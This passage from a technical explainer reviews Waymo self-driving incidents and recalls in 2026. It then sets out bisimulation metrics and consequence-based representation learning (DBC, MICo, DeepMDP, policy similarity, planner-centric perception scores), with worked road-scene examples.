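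The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It sent a remote assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

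A person made the immediate error in this case. The record doesn't show why the software needed to send a query, or whether the car would have stayed stopped without a reply. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the 2025 correction was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, and that NHTSA still has to establish what caused them.

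### Floodwater and closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The filing's section on the cause is blank. The software may have underestimated the danger or had no rule for stopping on a fast road. Either way, the car detected the relevant difference and still took the wrong action. When Waymo filed the recall in May, it was keeping its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding while it developed a permanent fix.

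The cases closest to the simulator tests involve roadworks. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that in the Bay Area events the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognize the construction zone.

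The wording does not settle the main question, which is whether the cars failed to recognize construction zones or recognized them but entered to avoid something else. In the first case a car has mistaken a closed lane for an open one, and in the second it has weighed the two dangers badly. PlanT 2.0 also misjudged roadworks, but this resemblance does not show which explanation is right, since both lead to a car driving between the cones. Waymo's software update addressed both possibilities at once, so even complete success would not have revealed which was responsible.

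Incidents continued after the update. Waymo returned to freeways on 25 June, and by the end of that month every car had the new software. Rivers reports eight more events involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the department's reasons included three cars that had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and a car that had tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic on another freeway.

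Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and issued a new recall of 4,488 cars. It was still working on a fix in late November and had reported no collisions or injuries from these events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The later events could have come from the original fault or from a new one.

Waymo could investigate this by borrowing the idea of paired routes, reconstructing one of these approaches in simulation and rerunning it without the other freeway hazard. If the car still entered the closed lane, avoiding that hazard could not be the whole explanation. If it stayed out, the engineers would have evidence that it had recognized the closure but given it too little weight.

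## Consequence similarity as a distance between states

A bisimulation metric measures how differently two situations turn out when an agent takes the same actions in both. It adds the difference in immediate reward to the difference between the situations that come next, measured in the same way. Appearance does not enter the calculation. "Pixels can change, but bisimilarity will stay the same," as Zhang and colleagues write in their paper on invariant representations.

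### From equivalent states to a distance

The definition starts from a Markov decision process, a description of the task that consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that state s′ comes next, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as a reward now. The probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a state must include everything that matters for the future, whether or not it is visible to a camera.

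Bisimulation began as a yes-or-no relation for comparing computational processes. For decision processes, it sorts the states into classes. Two states belong to the same class if, for every action,

1. the reward is the same in both, and
2. the probability of moving into each class is the same from both.

Because the second condition refers to classes, A and B can be equivalent even though continuing to drive leads to more sunny road from A and more wet road from B. An algorithm can find the classes by starting with all states in one group and splitting any group whose members break a condition, until no group needs splitting.

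The relation requires exact agreement, which makes it brittle. Suppose that driving on in the rain has a 1 per cent chance at each step of ending in a crash. A and B then fall into different classes, and the relation separates them as completely as it separates A from the printed wall, C. Estimated probabilities hardly ever match exactly, so a program that learned them from data would find almost no equivalent states. To solve this, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, which first appeared in 2004, turned the relation into a distance. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use, the distance between states s and t is

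d(s, t) = max over a of [ (1 − c) · |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c · W₁(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a); d) ]

The number c, between 0 and 1, sets how much future differences count relative to immediate ones. The maximum selects the action for which the two states differ most. The distance is zero exactly when the two states are bisimilar, and it grows gradually as their rewards and transition probabilities become more different.

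W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions over next states. If each distribution is pictured as piles of earth, with larger piles for more probable states, W₁ is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. Suppose that braking stops the car in time with a probability of 95 per cent on a dry road and 80 per cent on a wet one, and otherwise ends in a collision. Turning the dry-road distribution into the wet-road one takes moving 0.15 of the earth from "stopped" to "collision". If those two states are 1 apart, W₁ is 0.15. If the car stopped a metre further on instead of colliding, and that state were 0.01 from "stopped", W₁ would be 0.0015.

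Ferns and colleagues also tried a faster metric that compares the probabilities of reaching each class but ignores how far apart the classes are. They used both metrics to merge similar positions on a 5-by-5 grid. The faster one cut computing time by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but when future rewards counted heavily, it jumped from merging nothing to merging everything as they loosened the tolerance.

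### The three road scenes

In this example, c is 0.9 and the car has two actions, "go" and "stop". X is the end state after a crash.

| State | Go | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Open road in sun (A) | earns 1, stays in A | earns 0, stays in A |
| Open road in rain (B) | earns 1, stays in B | earns 0, stays in B |
| Printed wall (C) | earns −1, leads to X | earns 0, stays in C |
| End state (X) | earns 0, stays in X | earns 0, stays in X |

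Because nothing here is random, W₁ is the distance between the two next states, as Castro (2019) showed in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*.

For A and B, the rewards match under both actions, so only the second term remains:

d(A, B) = 0.9 · d(A, B), which gives d(A, B) = 0

For A and X, "go" reveals the larger difference, because it earns 1 in A and nothing in X:

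d(A, X) = 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · d(A, X), which gives d(A, X) = 1

For A and C, "go" earns 1 in one state and −1 in the other, and then leaves the car in A or X:

d(A, C) = 0.1 · 2 + 0.9 · d(A, X) = 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1

"Stop" would give only 0.9 · 1.1 = 0.99, so the maximum is 1.1. Most of this distance comes from the driving the car can no longer do after the crash, and only 0.2 comes from the first-step rewards.

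The next table compares these results with pixel distances, which are invented for illustration.

| Pair | Pixel distance (invented) | Bisimulation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny road and wet road (A, B) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sunny road and printed wall (A, C) | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The two measures rank the pairs in opposite order. An agent that generalized according to the last column would keep driving in the rain and would have no reason to treat the wall like the road.

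The distances depend on the rewards the designers chose, so a harm that the reward leaves out adds nothing to them. With a crash penalty of 1, waiting at the wall is 0.1 from having crashed, since neither state offers any further reward. With a penalty of 100, that distance rises to 10 and d(A, C) rises to 11.

The metric also gives a sensible answer for the slippery road that broke the relation. If "go" in B leads to X with a probability of 1 per cent, then

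d(A, B) = 0.9 · [0.99 · d(A, B) + 0.01 · d(A, X)]

which gives about 0.08. The wet road is slightly different from the dry one, and the wall is still more than ten times as far away.

### Why the recursion has one solution

The formula defines d in terms of itself. A program can approximate d by setting every distance to zero and then applying the formula repeatedly, each time putting the latest distances into the right-hand side.

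| Rounds | d(A, B) | d(A, X) | d(A, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.190 | 0.290 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.651 | 0.751 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.995 | 1.095 |

Each round takes one more future step into account and multiplies the remaining error by 0.9. The same would happen from any other starting point. Suppose the largest difference between two candidate distances, over all pairs of states, is e. The average distance that any given plan moves the earth then differs by at most e, so after one round the results differ by at most c · e, which is 0.9 · e here. If both candidates were solutions, applying the formula would leave them unchanged, so e could be no greater than 0.9 · e, which means e is zero and the two solutions are identical.

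Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, describe the same calculation as a game. A challenger, trying to expose a difference between two states, chooses an action in one of them. A matcher answers with an action in the other, which for the original metric has to be the same action. The matcher also decides how to pair up the random outcomes. The challenger collects the difference in reward, and play continues from the next pair of states. For A and C, the challenger calls "go" every time and collects 2, then 1 at every later step:

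0.1 · (2 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.1 · (2 + 9) = 1.1

The game is useful for tasks without discounting, where the argument about shrinking errors fails. At c = 1, the equation for A and B becomes d(A, B) = d(A, B), which any number satisfies. Zurek and colleagues define the distance as the amount the challenger can secure against the best matcher, which is zero for A and B. This distance can also be infinite, as for A and X, whose rewards differ by 1 at every step forever.

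### What a small distance guarantees

Let V\*(s) be the value of state s under the best possible policy. Ferns and colleagues proved that, for any discount factor γ of at most c,

(1 − c) · |V\*(s) − V\*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

With γ = 0.9, driving on forever in A is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In C the best choice is to stop, which is worth 0. The left-hand side is 0.1 · 10 = 1, and the right-hand side is 1.1. The right-hand side is larger because the metric includes the crash, which the best policy avoids. For the slippery version of B, the two sides are equal.

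The bound also limits the harm of treating one state like another. Suppose an agent in t takes the action that is best in s and then acts as well as possible. Applying the proof to each action separately shows that the agent loses at most 2d(s, t)/(1 − c). If it copies the dry-road action on the slippery road, the limit is about 1.7, compared with a state value of about 9.2. For A and C the limit is 22, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The actual loss from copying "go" in C is 1, so a large distance indicates possible harm but does not estimate its size.

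These guarantees become weak when a program merges many states. If it puts every state within ε of a chosen centre into one cluster, Ferns and colleagues' simple bound allows a state's value to differ from its cluster's by up to 2ε/((1 − c)(1 − γ)). If c and γ are both 0.9, rewards are between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.01, the bound allows an error of up to 2 on values that can't exceed 10.

Two states can have the same value and still be far apart, so the converse of the value bound does not hold. Of the two lorry scenes from earlier, one is passable only on the left and the other only on the right. If passing safely earns 1 and leads to the open road, while steering the wrong way earns −1 and leads to X, the scenes have the same value. But the results of "left" differ between them as much as the results of "go" differ between A and C, so their distance is also 1.1.

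The bound covers only the best policy. A badly trained agent might go when it is in A and stop when it is in B, which gives the two states values of 10 and 0 under its policy even though d(A, B) is zero.

In *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) extended the metric to states from two different decision processes and proved tighter bounds for transferring a policy between the processes. Engineers could use such a distance to compare a scene in a driving simulator with its counterpart on a real road, if they had an accurate description of both.

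### Distances that follow a policy

The original metric requires a lot of computation. In *MICo*, Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) put the amount needed in practice as roughly proportional to the number of actions times the fifth power of the number of states. The metric also requires the exact probabilities of all next states, which an agent that learns from experience does not have.

Castro's objection is that the metric is too pessimistic, because it counts every action, however foolish. A road beside a ditch and a road beside a cliff are far apart if "swerve off the road" is one of the actions, although no competent driver would take it. His alternative compares only what happens under one policy, π:

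d_π(s, t) = (1 − c) · |R_π(s) − R_π(t)| + c · W₁(P_π(s), P_π(t); d_π)

Here R_π(s) is the average reward in s when the agent follows π, and P_π(s) gives the probabilities of the next states. Castro leaves out the factor 1 − c, which affects only the scale. The value bound now holds for π, and the challenger in the game no longer has a choice. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) starts from this form for agents built on language models.

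However, the distance ignores the consequences of actions the policy does not take. If a policy always stops, A, B and C are all at distance zero, because the car never reaches what is in front of it. Likewise, if a policy never brakes on a clear road, a clear road with another car close behind is at distance zero from one without. Castro accepts that worst-case comparison is desirable where the aim is to guarantee safe behaviour. The distance also changes whenever the policy does, so an agent that uses it during training has to learn from a distance that keeps changing.

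Lax bisimulation relaxes the original metric in another way. It keeps all the actions but allows an action in one state to be matched with any action in the other. Matching "left" in one lorry scene with "right" in the other puts the scenes at distance zero, so mirror images count as the same problem. An agent that merges them then needs a separate way to tell which action to take.

### Similarity of best actions

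Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that rewards can mislead in both directions. Two states may call for the same behaviour but pay differently, or pay the same but call for different behaviour. Their policy similarity metric therefore replaces the difference in reward with a difference between the best policy's actions:

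d\*(s, t) = D(π\*(s), π\*(t)) + γ · W₁(P_π\*(s), P_π\*(t); d\*)

When the actions are discrete, D is 0 if the best policy acts the same way in both states and 1 if it always acts differently. The table compares the metrics on the scale of the road example, using the best policy for metrics that depend on a policy.

| Metric | Sunny and wet road (A, B) | Sunny road and wall (A, C) | Lorry passable on left, lorry passable on right |
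|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Lax bisimulation | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One policy | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Policy similarity | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

All four separate the wall from the road. Only the first and last separate the lorry scenes, and the last separates them weakly because the best actions differ at only one step.

Agarwal and colleagues proved a bound on the error from copying behaviour from one environment to another. Suppose an agent in a new environment always takes the action that is best in the most similar familiar state. Its total disagreement with the best policy, with later steps discounted by a factor γ, is then at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the distance between its starting state and that state's match. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 19 times that distance. The bound covers disagreements about actions regardless of their consequences, so a harmless lane change counts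 as much as a swerve into traffic.

Dropping rewards also removes information that some agents need. In Whitehead and Ballard's row of seven positions, moving right is always best, so the policy similarity metric puts every pair at distance zero (if the end state counts as one more place to move right). An agent that merged these positions and learned from value estimates would have the instability that Whitehead and Ballard found. The metric also requires the best policy for the training environments, or a good approximation, and assumes that there is only one best policy. If passing a cone on the left is exactly as good as passing it on the right, the distance depends on which side the chosen policy passes on.

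### MICo and states that differ from themselves

MICo stands for "matching under independent couplings". It compares states under one policy, as Castro's metric does, but replaces the Wasserstein distance with a plain average over next states drawn separately for s and t:

U(s, t) = |R_π(s) − R_π(t)| + γ · average of U(s′, t′)

An agent can estimate this average from its own experience without knowing any probabilities. The exact calculation also requires less computation, and the amount grows with the fourth power of the number of states. If nothing is random, the result equals Castro's distance.

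When outcomes are random, however, a state can be at a distance from itself. Castro and colleagues give an example with two states. State x earns 1 and then leads to x or y with equal probability, while y earns nothing and lasts for ever. With γ = 0.9, the distance between x and y satisfies

U(x, y) = 1 + 0.9 · ½ · U(x, y), which gives about 1.82

To compare x with itself, MICo draws two next states separately. Half the time one draw gives x and the other gives y, so

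U(x, x) = 0.9 · [¼ · U(x, x) + ½ · U(x, y)], which gives about 1.06

The Wasserstein distance avoids this by pairing x with x and y with y, which gives a distance of zero. In *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022) object to separate draws mainly because such draws can change the order of the distances. Two deterministic states whose rewards differ by 0.1 at every step are 1 apart on this scale, so under MICo they are closer than x is to itself. In driving, a crossing where a pedestrian might step out could seem unlike itself merely because it is unpredictable. Bertran and colleagues found the same fault in the sampled estimates used for policy similarity. They fix this by using the same random numbers for both states, so that identical states always get identical outcomes.

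Castro and colleagues proved that, for any policy, the full MICo distance between two states is still at least as large as the difference between their values. They also defined a reduced version that subtracts half of each state's distance to itself, so that every state is at distance zero from itself. The reduced distance does not guarantee the same bound. Between x and y it is about 1.29, while their values differ by 1.82. On randomly generated decision processes, the reduced distance still exceeded the difference in value on average.

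### Scoring perception errors by their effect on a plan

Engineers face a related problem when they compare object detectors for self-driving cars. Standard scores weight missed and false detections much the same wherever they occur, although a falsely detected car directly ahead matters more than one 30 metres behind. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed running a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measuring how much its plan changes.

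Their planner is a network that receives objects and a simple map and gives a probability for each place where the car might be at several moments over the next few seconds. The score, called planning KL-divergence (PKL), adds up the differences over those moments:

PKL = Σ_Δ KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | true objects) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | detected objects) )

where x_{t+Δ} is the car's position a time Δ from now, and KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P · log(P/Q), summed over all positions. Suppose that at one moment the planner gives a probability of 90 per cent to having driven on and 10 per cent to having stopped. A phantom car ahead reverses these figures, which adds

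0.9 · log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

A phantom pedestrian on the pavement who leaves the probabilities unchanged adds nothing. A perfect detector scores zero.

Philion and colleagues used PKL to rank the mistakes of a leading detector on recorded drives from Boston and Singapore. In the worst case, a false object appeared directly in front of the car and made the truck ahead seem to be reversing, so the planner predicted that the car would stop. In the best case, the detector reported several people who were not there, but the car was waiting at a traffic light and its plan did not change. People also compared pairs of flawed detections that PKL and a standard score ranked in opposite order. Their judgment of which was more dangerous matched PKL's ranking in 79 per cent of 730 responses, though some of their comments suggested they had not understood the task.

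Like the policy similarity metric, PKL compares intended behaviour but not its consequences. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) describes cases where the size of a change in behaviour doesn't match the harm it does. A phantom cone may cause a long but harmless detour, while a small sideways error makes the car hit a real cone. If an obstacle can be passed equally well on either side, an error that switches the car from one side to the other changes the path a great deal without making the outcome worse.

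Li and Yang's own score uses the planner's estimates of how good each action is. It is the largest drop that a perception error causes in the estimated advantage of the truly best action over any alternative. In one of their examples, a cone stands safely to one side of the car, but the detector places it in the car's path. The penalty is 10 for hitting a cone and 5 for braking hard. Driving on is better than braking by 5 with the true position and worse by 5 with the detected position, so the error reduces the advantage of driving on by 10. When this score and PKL disagreed about which of two real errors was worse, human drivers agreed with Li and Yang's score 61 per cent of the time.

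Both scores depend on the planner used to compute them. Li and Yang tested a planner that brakes gently for comfort, in a car travelling at 14 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle that the detector had missed. The miss scored worst at 30 metres, the distance at which the car could only just have stopped. At 20 or 25 metres, it would have crashed even with perfect detection. A planner that brakes harder can stop the car in about 20 metres, so the distance at which a miss is most serious changes with the planner. Li and Yang therefore advise comparing scores only when they come from the same planner, and only after testing that planner thoroughly.

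If a planner gives the wrong weight to parts of a scene, a score based on it will too. If engineers judged detectors with a planner that relies on cones at roadworks, as PlanT 2.0 does, missing a cone would count as a serious error, but missing a warning sign might hardly affect the score.

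## How an encoder is trained on consequences

A car that learns from camera images cannot compute the exact bisimulation metric, because it has only a record of what it saw, what it did and what happened next. Several methods use this record to train the encoder so that the distance between two representations approximates the difference in consequences.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang and colleagues introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) in their paper on invariant representations. DBC trains three networks in turn: an encoder φ, a policy, and a dynamics model P̂ that predicts the next representation. Each training round has six steps.

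1. The agent encodes its observation, chooses an action, and stores the observation, action, reward and next observation in a memory called a replay buffer.
2. The program draws a random batch from the buffer and pairs it with a shuffled copy of itself, so that each observation i gets a random partner j.
3. The encoder turns the two observations into representations zᵢ and zⱼ.
4. The program takes the difference between the two recorded rewards.
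5. The dynamics model predicts the next representation for each observation, as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean and a spread.
6. The program adds the reward difference to the discounted distance between the two predictions, and adjusts the encoder to bring the distance between zᵢ and zⱼ closer to that sum.

The loss for step 6 is

J(φ) = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ · W₂( P̂(· | z̄ᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(· | z̄ⱼ, aⱼ) ) )²

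where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two lists. The bars over z mean that the program holds the predictions fixed during the update. Without them, it could lower the loss by moving the target towards the present distance.

W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that squares each distance before averaging and takes the square root at the end. DBC uses it because it has an exact formula for two Gaussians with means μ and covariances Σ:

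W₂² = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Σᵢ^½ − Σⱼ^½‖²

If the numbers in a representation vary independently, the last term is the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations.

Suppose an untrained encoder places the sunny road (A) and the printed wall (C) only 0.1 apart. The buffer contains a drive forward from each, with rewards of 1 and −1. For A, the dynamics model predicts a mean of (1.0, 0.5) and standard deviations of (0.1, 0.1). For C, it predicts a mean of (0.6, 0.9) and standard deviations of (0.3, 0.1). Then

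W₂ = √(0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² + 0²) = 0.6

and with γ = 0.9 the target is 2 + 0.9 · 0.6 = 2.54. The next table adds the wet road (B), with invented numbers.

| Pair | Present distance | Reward difference | W₂ | Target | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | moves them together |
| A and C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.54 | moves them apart |

DBC leaves out the factor 1 − c, so its distances are ten times those in the earlier road example. For a policy that always drives on, the exact distance between A and C is therefore 11. The target approaches 11 over many updates, as the encoder learns to separate the open road from the state after a crash. This happens only if the buffer contains a drive into such a wall, because otherwise C never appears in a pair.

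### Where the approximation breaks

DBC compares predictions using W₂, but its encoder learns a different distance. If two predictions have equal spreads and means that differ by 0.4 in each of two numbers, W₂ is 0.57, while the encoder's distance would be 0.8. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, point out that differences like this put DBC outside the conditions under which a single solution has been proved to exist. Castro and colleagues object to the assumption that predictions are Gaussian. If a pedestrian either steps out or stays on the kerb, a single Gaussian is centred between the two outcomes, where the pedestrian will probably never be.

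A more serious error comes from sampling the actions separately. Suppose the policy drives on half the time and stops half the time, in both A and B. Driving on earns 1, stopping earns 0, and the car stays in the same state either way. The average rewards are equal, so the exact distance for this policy is zero. But DBC compares single samples, and in half of the pairs one car drives on while the other stops. The average reward difference is then 0.5, and the distance settles where

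d(A, B) = 0.5 + 0.9 · d(A, B), which gives 5

The distance between A and the state after a crash is also 5 under this policy, so the encoder would place the wet road as far from the sunny road as a wreck is. The training method itself causes this wrong splitting. The same calculation also gives a positive target, which no encoder can meet, when the program compares an observation with itself. Bertran and colleagues conclude that no combination of distance and dynamics model satisfies DBC's sampled equation.

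Their repair, the shared random numbers described earlier, is called entangled sampling. Many policies choose a continuous action such as steering by computing

action = tanh( μ(z) + ε · σ(z) )

where the network supplies μ and σ, ε is random noise, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The program uses one ε for both observations, and it also shares the noise when it samples the next representations. In the example above, both cars then drive on or both stop, so d(A, B) falls to 0 while the distance to the wreck stays at 5.

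The replay buffer causes another error. DBC's distance is supposed to follow the current policy, but *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) points out that the recorded rewards come from earlier policies. A buffer may still contain drives from early in training, when the car swerved at random. If one of them ended against a barrier, the encoder may place the clear road where it began farther from other clear roads because of swerves that the car no longer makes. Bertran and colleagues avoid this by sampling new actions from the current policy. The buffer doesn't contain the results of those actions, so the method must use learned predictions of rewards and next representations.

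Even an exact distance for the current policy may fail to remove distractors. Luo and colleagues show that it is guaranteed to remove them if the policy ignores them. If the car slows down unnecessarily under dark clouds, it gets less reward there, and the distance between cloudy and clear skies is no longer zero. Training then pushes the encoder to keep representing the clouds, and the policy can keep reacting to them. The original metric avoids this by comparing every action, but it is too hard to estimate from images.

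### Representations that explode or collapse

The dynamics model learns at the same time as the encoder, and its errors can compound. Suppose two situations earn equal rewards, but the model always predicts next representations 1.2 times as far apart as the present ones. The target is then 0.9 · 1.2 = 1.08 times the present distance. If the encoder reaches its target in every round, the distance grows more than 2,000-fold in 100 rounds. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong observed this kind of explosion when they trained DBC to balance a pole with rare rewards.

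Their repair relies on a limit that every exact bisimulation metric obeys. If c_R and c_T are the weights on present and future differences,

largest distance ≤ c_R · (R_max − R_min) / (1 − c_T)

With rewards between −1 and 1, c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.9, no two states can be more than 20 apart. All representations therefore fit inside a ball of radius 10, and the program scales down any representation that would fall outside it, including the dynamics model's predictions. Another method, SimSR, scales every representation to length 1 and compares only directions.

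A limit on length does nothing about the opposite fault, in which all the representations shrink to a single point. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong proved that if outcomes are not random, the average distance between states under one policy is

average distance = c_R / (1 − c_T) · average difference in reward

An agent that has not yet found a reward earns zero everywhere, so the right-hand side is zero and the correct representation for its current policy maps every observation to the same list. An agent with that representation has to act the same way everywhere, which makes the first reward harder to find. The original metric would keep the states apart if any action in any of them led to a reward, but the agent cannot yet know that.

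Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong add two training signals to prevent this. The first is an extra reward for reaching situations that the dynamics model predicted badly, which encourages exploration and makes rewards differ between states. This reward also changes the distances the encoder learns, although its influence should fade as predictions improve. The second signal trains the encoder to keep enough information for another network to infer which action led from one observation to the next.

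*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) instead replaces the recorded rewards with predicted ones. It proves that the distances then cannot all be zero if the predictions contain random errors. This keeps the representations apart, but while every true reward is zero, the reward differences come only from those errors. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect the states furthest apart to have the most different consequences.

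### Predicting rewards and representations

An encoder can also learn about consequences without any comparison of pairs. In the method of Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, one network predicts the reward from the representation and the action, and another predicts the next representation. When outcomes are not random, the two losses are

reward loss = | R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a) |

transition loss = ‖ φ(s′) − P̄(φ(s), a) ‖

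where R̄ and P̄ are the two predictions and s′ is the state that actually followed. Predicting one's own next representation is called self-prediction. Four of the five distance-based methods that Luo and colleagues compared, including DBC, also train the encoder this way. MICo is the exception.

Gelada and colleagues proved that small losses rule out some wrong merging. Let L_R and L_P be the largest reward and transition losses over all states and actions. K_R and K_P limit how quickly the predicted reward and next representation can change as the representation changes. The bisimulation distance then satisfies

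d(s, t) ≤ (1 − γ)K_R / (1 − γK_P) · ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖ + 2 · ( L_R + γL_P K_R / (1 − γK_P) )

With γ = 0.9, both limits at 1 and both losses at 0.01, this becomes

d(s, t) ≤ ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖ + 0.2

Two states with the same representation can then be at most 0.2 apart. The sunny road and the printed wall are 1.1 apart, so an encoder with such low losses must give them different representations.

The guarantee depends on the losses being small in every state, including at the wall, but training measures only their average over the states the agent visits. Gelada and colleagues also proved a bound on differences in value that uses this average, but it divides the average loss by how often the policy visits each state. For a scene that takes up a millionth of the driving time, the allowance for error includes a million times the average loss. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing about rare scenes,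 which are often the ones where wrongly merging scenes is most dangerous.

The inequality also limits only how close representations can be, so the encoder can still wrongly split equivalent states by placing them far apart. DBC's loss penalizes distances that are too small or too large.

In practice, DeepMDP can still merge equivalent states. Gelada and colleagues tested it on an agent that earns rewards for running clockwise around a ring-shaped track. The encoder reduced a greyscale image 32 pixels wide to two numbers, which came to match the agent's position on the track. When the image contained four identical tracks, the encoder represented matching positions on all four almost identically. An autoencoder, which learns to compress an image and rebuild it, produced a less meaningful representation even when it rebuilt the images almost perfectly.

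Self-prediction can also collapse. If every representation is zero, the next one is perfectly predictable, and only the reward loss pushes the encoder away from this solution. Gelada and colleagues found that training stayed near it for some time before moving away. If all the recorded rewards are also zero, the all-zero representation has zero total loss, so sparse rewards are a problem here as well as in DBC.

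### Predicting the action

The action-prediction signal that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong added is known as inverse dynamics. It is attractive because it needs no reward and ignores clouds, which reveal nothing about how the car has just steered. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, asked whether an encoder trained only on this signal keeps everything that a policy needs. They expressed the objective as

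J_inv = I(Aₜ ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ)

which measures how much a later representation reveals about the action, given the present one.

The counterexample from Rakelly and colleagues has two starting states, and a different action leads to the reward from each. The lorry scenes have the same structure, since the car can safely pass only on the left in one and only on the right in the other. If the encoder gives both scenes the same representation, the next image still shows which way the car steered, so the action remains perfectly predictable and J_inv is at its maximum. But the policy then has to steer the same way in both scenes, which is wrong in one of them. Rakelly and colleagues calculated that the best policy earns 1.0 with the original states and that planning with the merged ones earns 0.5. Training the encoder to predict the current reward as well does not help if that reward is the same in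 both states.

Rakelly and colleagues found the same fault in a simple video game where an agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They trained the encoders on 50,000 steps of random play and then froze them. The agent controls the paddle but not the fruit, and the encoder trained on inverse dynamics recorded the fruit's position poorly. They give a car at a red light as a realistic parallel. The car doesn't control the light's colour, so its encoder may drop it, and the car may then drive through the red light.

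Inverse dynamics is a weak protection against collapse when rewards are rare. It keeps the representation from becoming empty, but it mainly preserves information about what the agent controls. The representation may omit the colour of a traffic light until a penalty for running a red light enters the buffer.

Predicting the future from both the present representation and the action does keep enough information. Rakelly and colleagues proved this for every possible reward, using the objective

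J_fwd = I(Zₜ₊₁ ; Zₜ, Aₜ) = H(Zₜ₊₁) − H(Zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ, Aₜ)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the next representation, which self-prediction also reduces. The first term rewards variety among representations, so an empty representation no longer scores well. But the encoder must now retain everything predictable, including a cloud drifting steadily across the sky. It can still discard noise that changes at random from moment to moment.

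The training objective has to include the action. In another version of the game, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. An encoder trained to predict the future from the present alone did no better than chance at representing whether the gripper was open, because a single action can open or close the gripper regardless of its current state.

### What reconstruction keeps and a single reward discards

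An autoencoder has to keep whatever covers many pixels, because its loss adds up the errors over the whole image. Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on a driving task with images of 84 by 420 pixels (35,280 pixels). Suppose clouds cover a third of such an image and a traffic light covers 36 pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1.

| Mistake in the rebuilt image | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Clouds wrong by 0.1 at every pixel | 11,760 × 0.1² ≈ 118 |
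| Traffic light completely wrong | 36 × 1² = 36 |

An encoder with room for only one of them reduces its loss more by recording the clouds, and recording buildings reduces the loss in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues mapped the representations of a simulated walking robot, an autoencoder placed images of the same pose far apart if their backgrounds differed, while DBC placed them close together.

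DBC can drop the clouds because they affect neither the reward nor anything that later affects it, but it also drops everything else like that. Zhang and colleagues proved that an ideal bisimulation representation supports a new task if the new reward depends only on factors that already affected the old one. In their experiments, an encoder trained on walking could also support standing and running. They note that it would not support picking up objects, because objects don't affect a reward for walking.

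The same can happen within a single task if the reward gives little weight to something important. The reward in Zhang and colleagues' driving test was

reward = metres of progress − 0.0001 · impulse − |steering|

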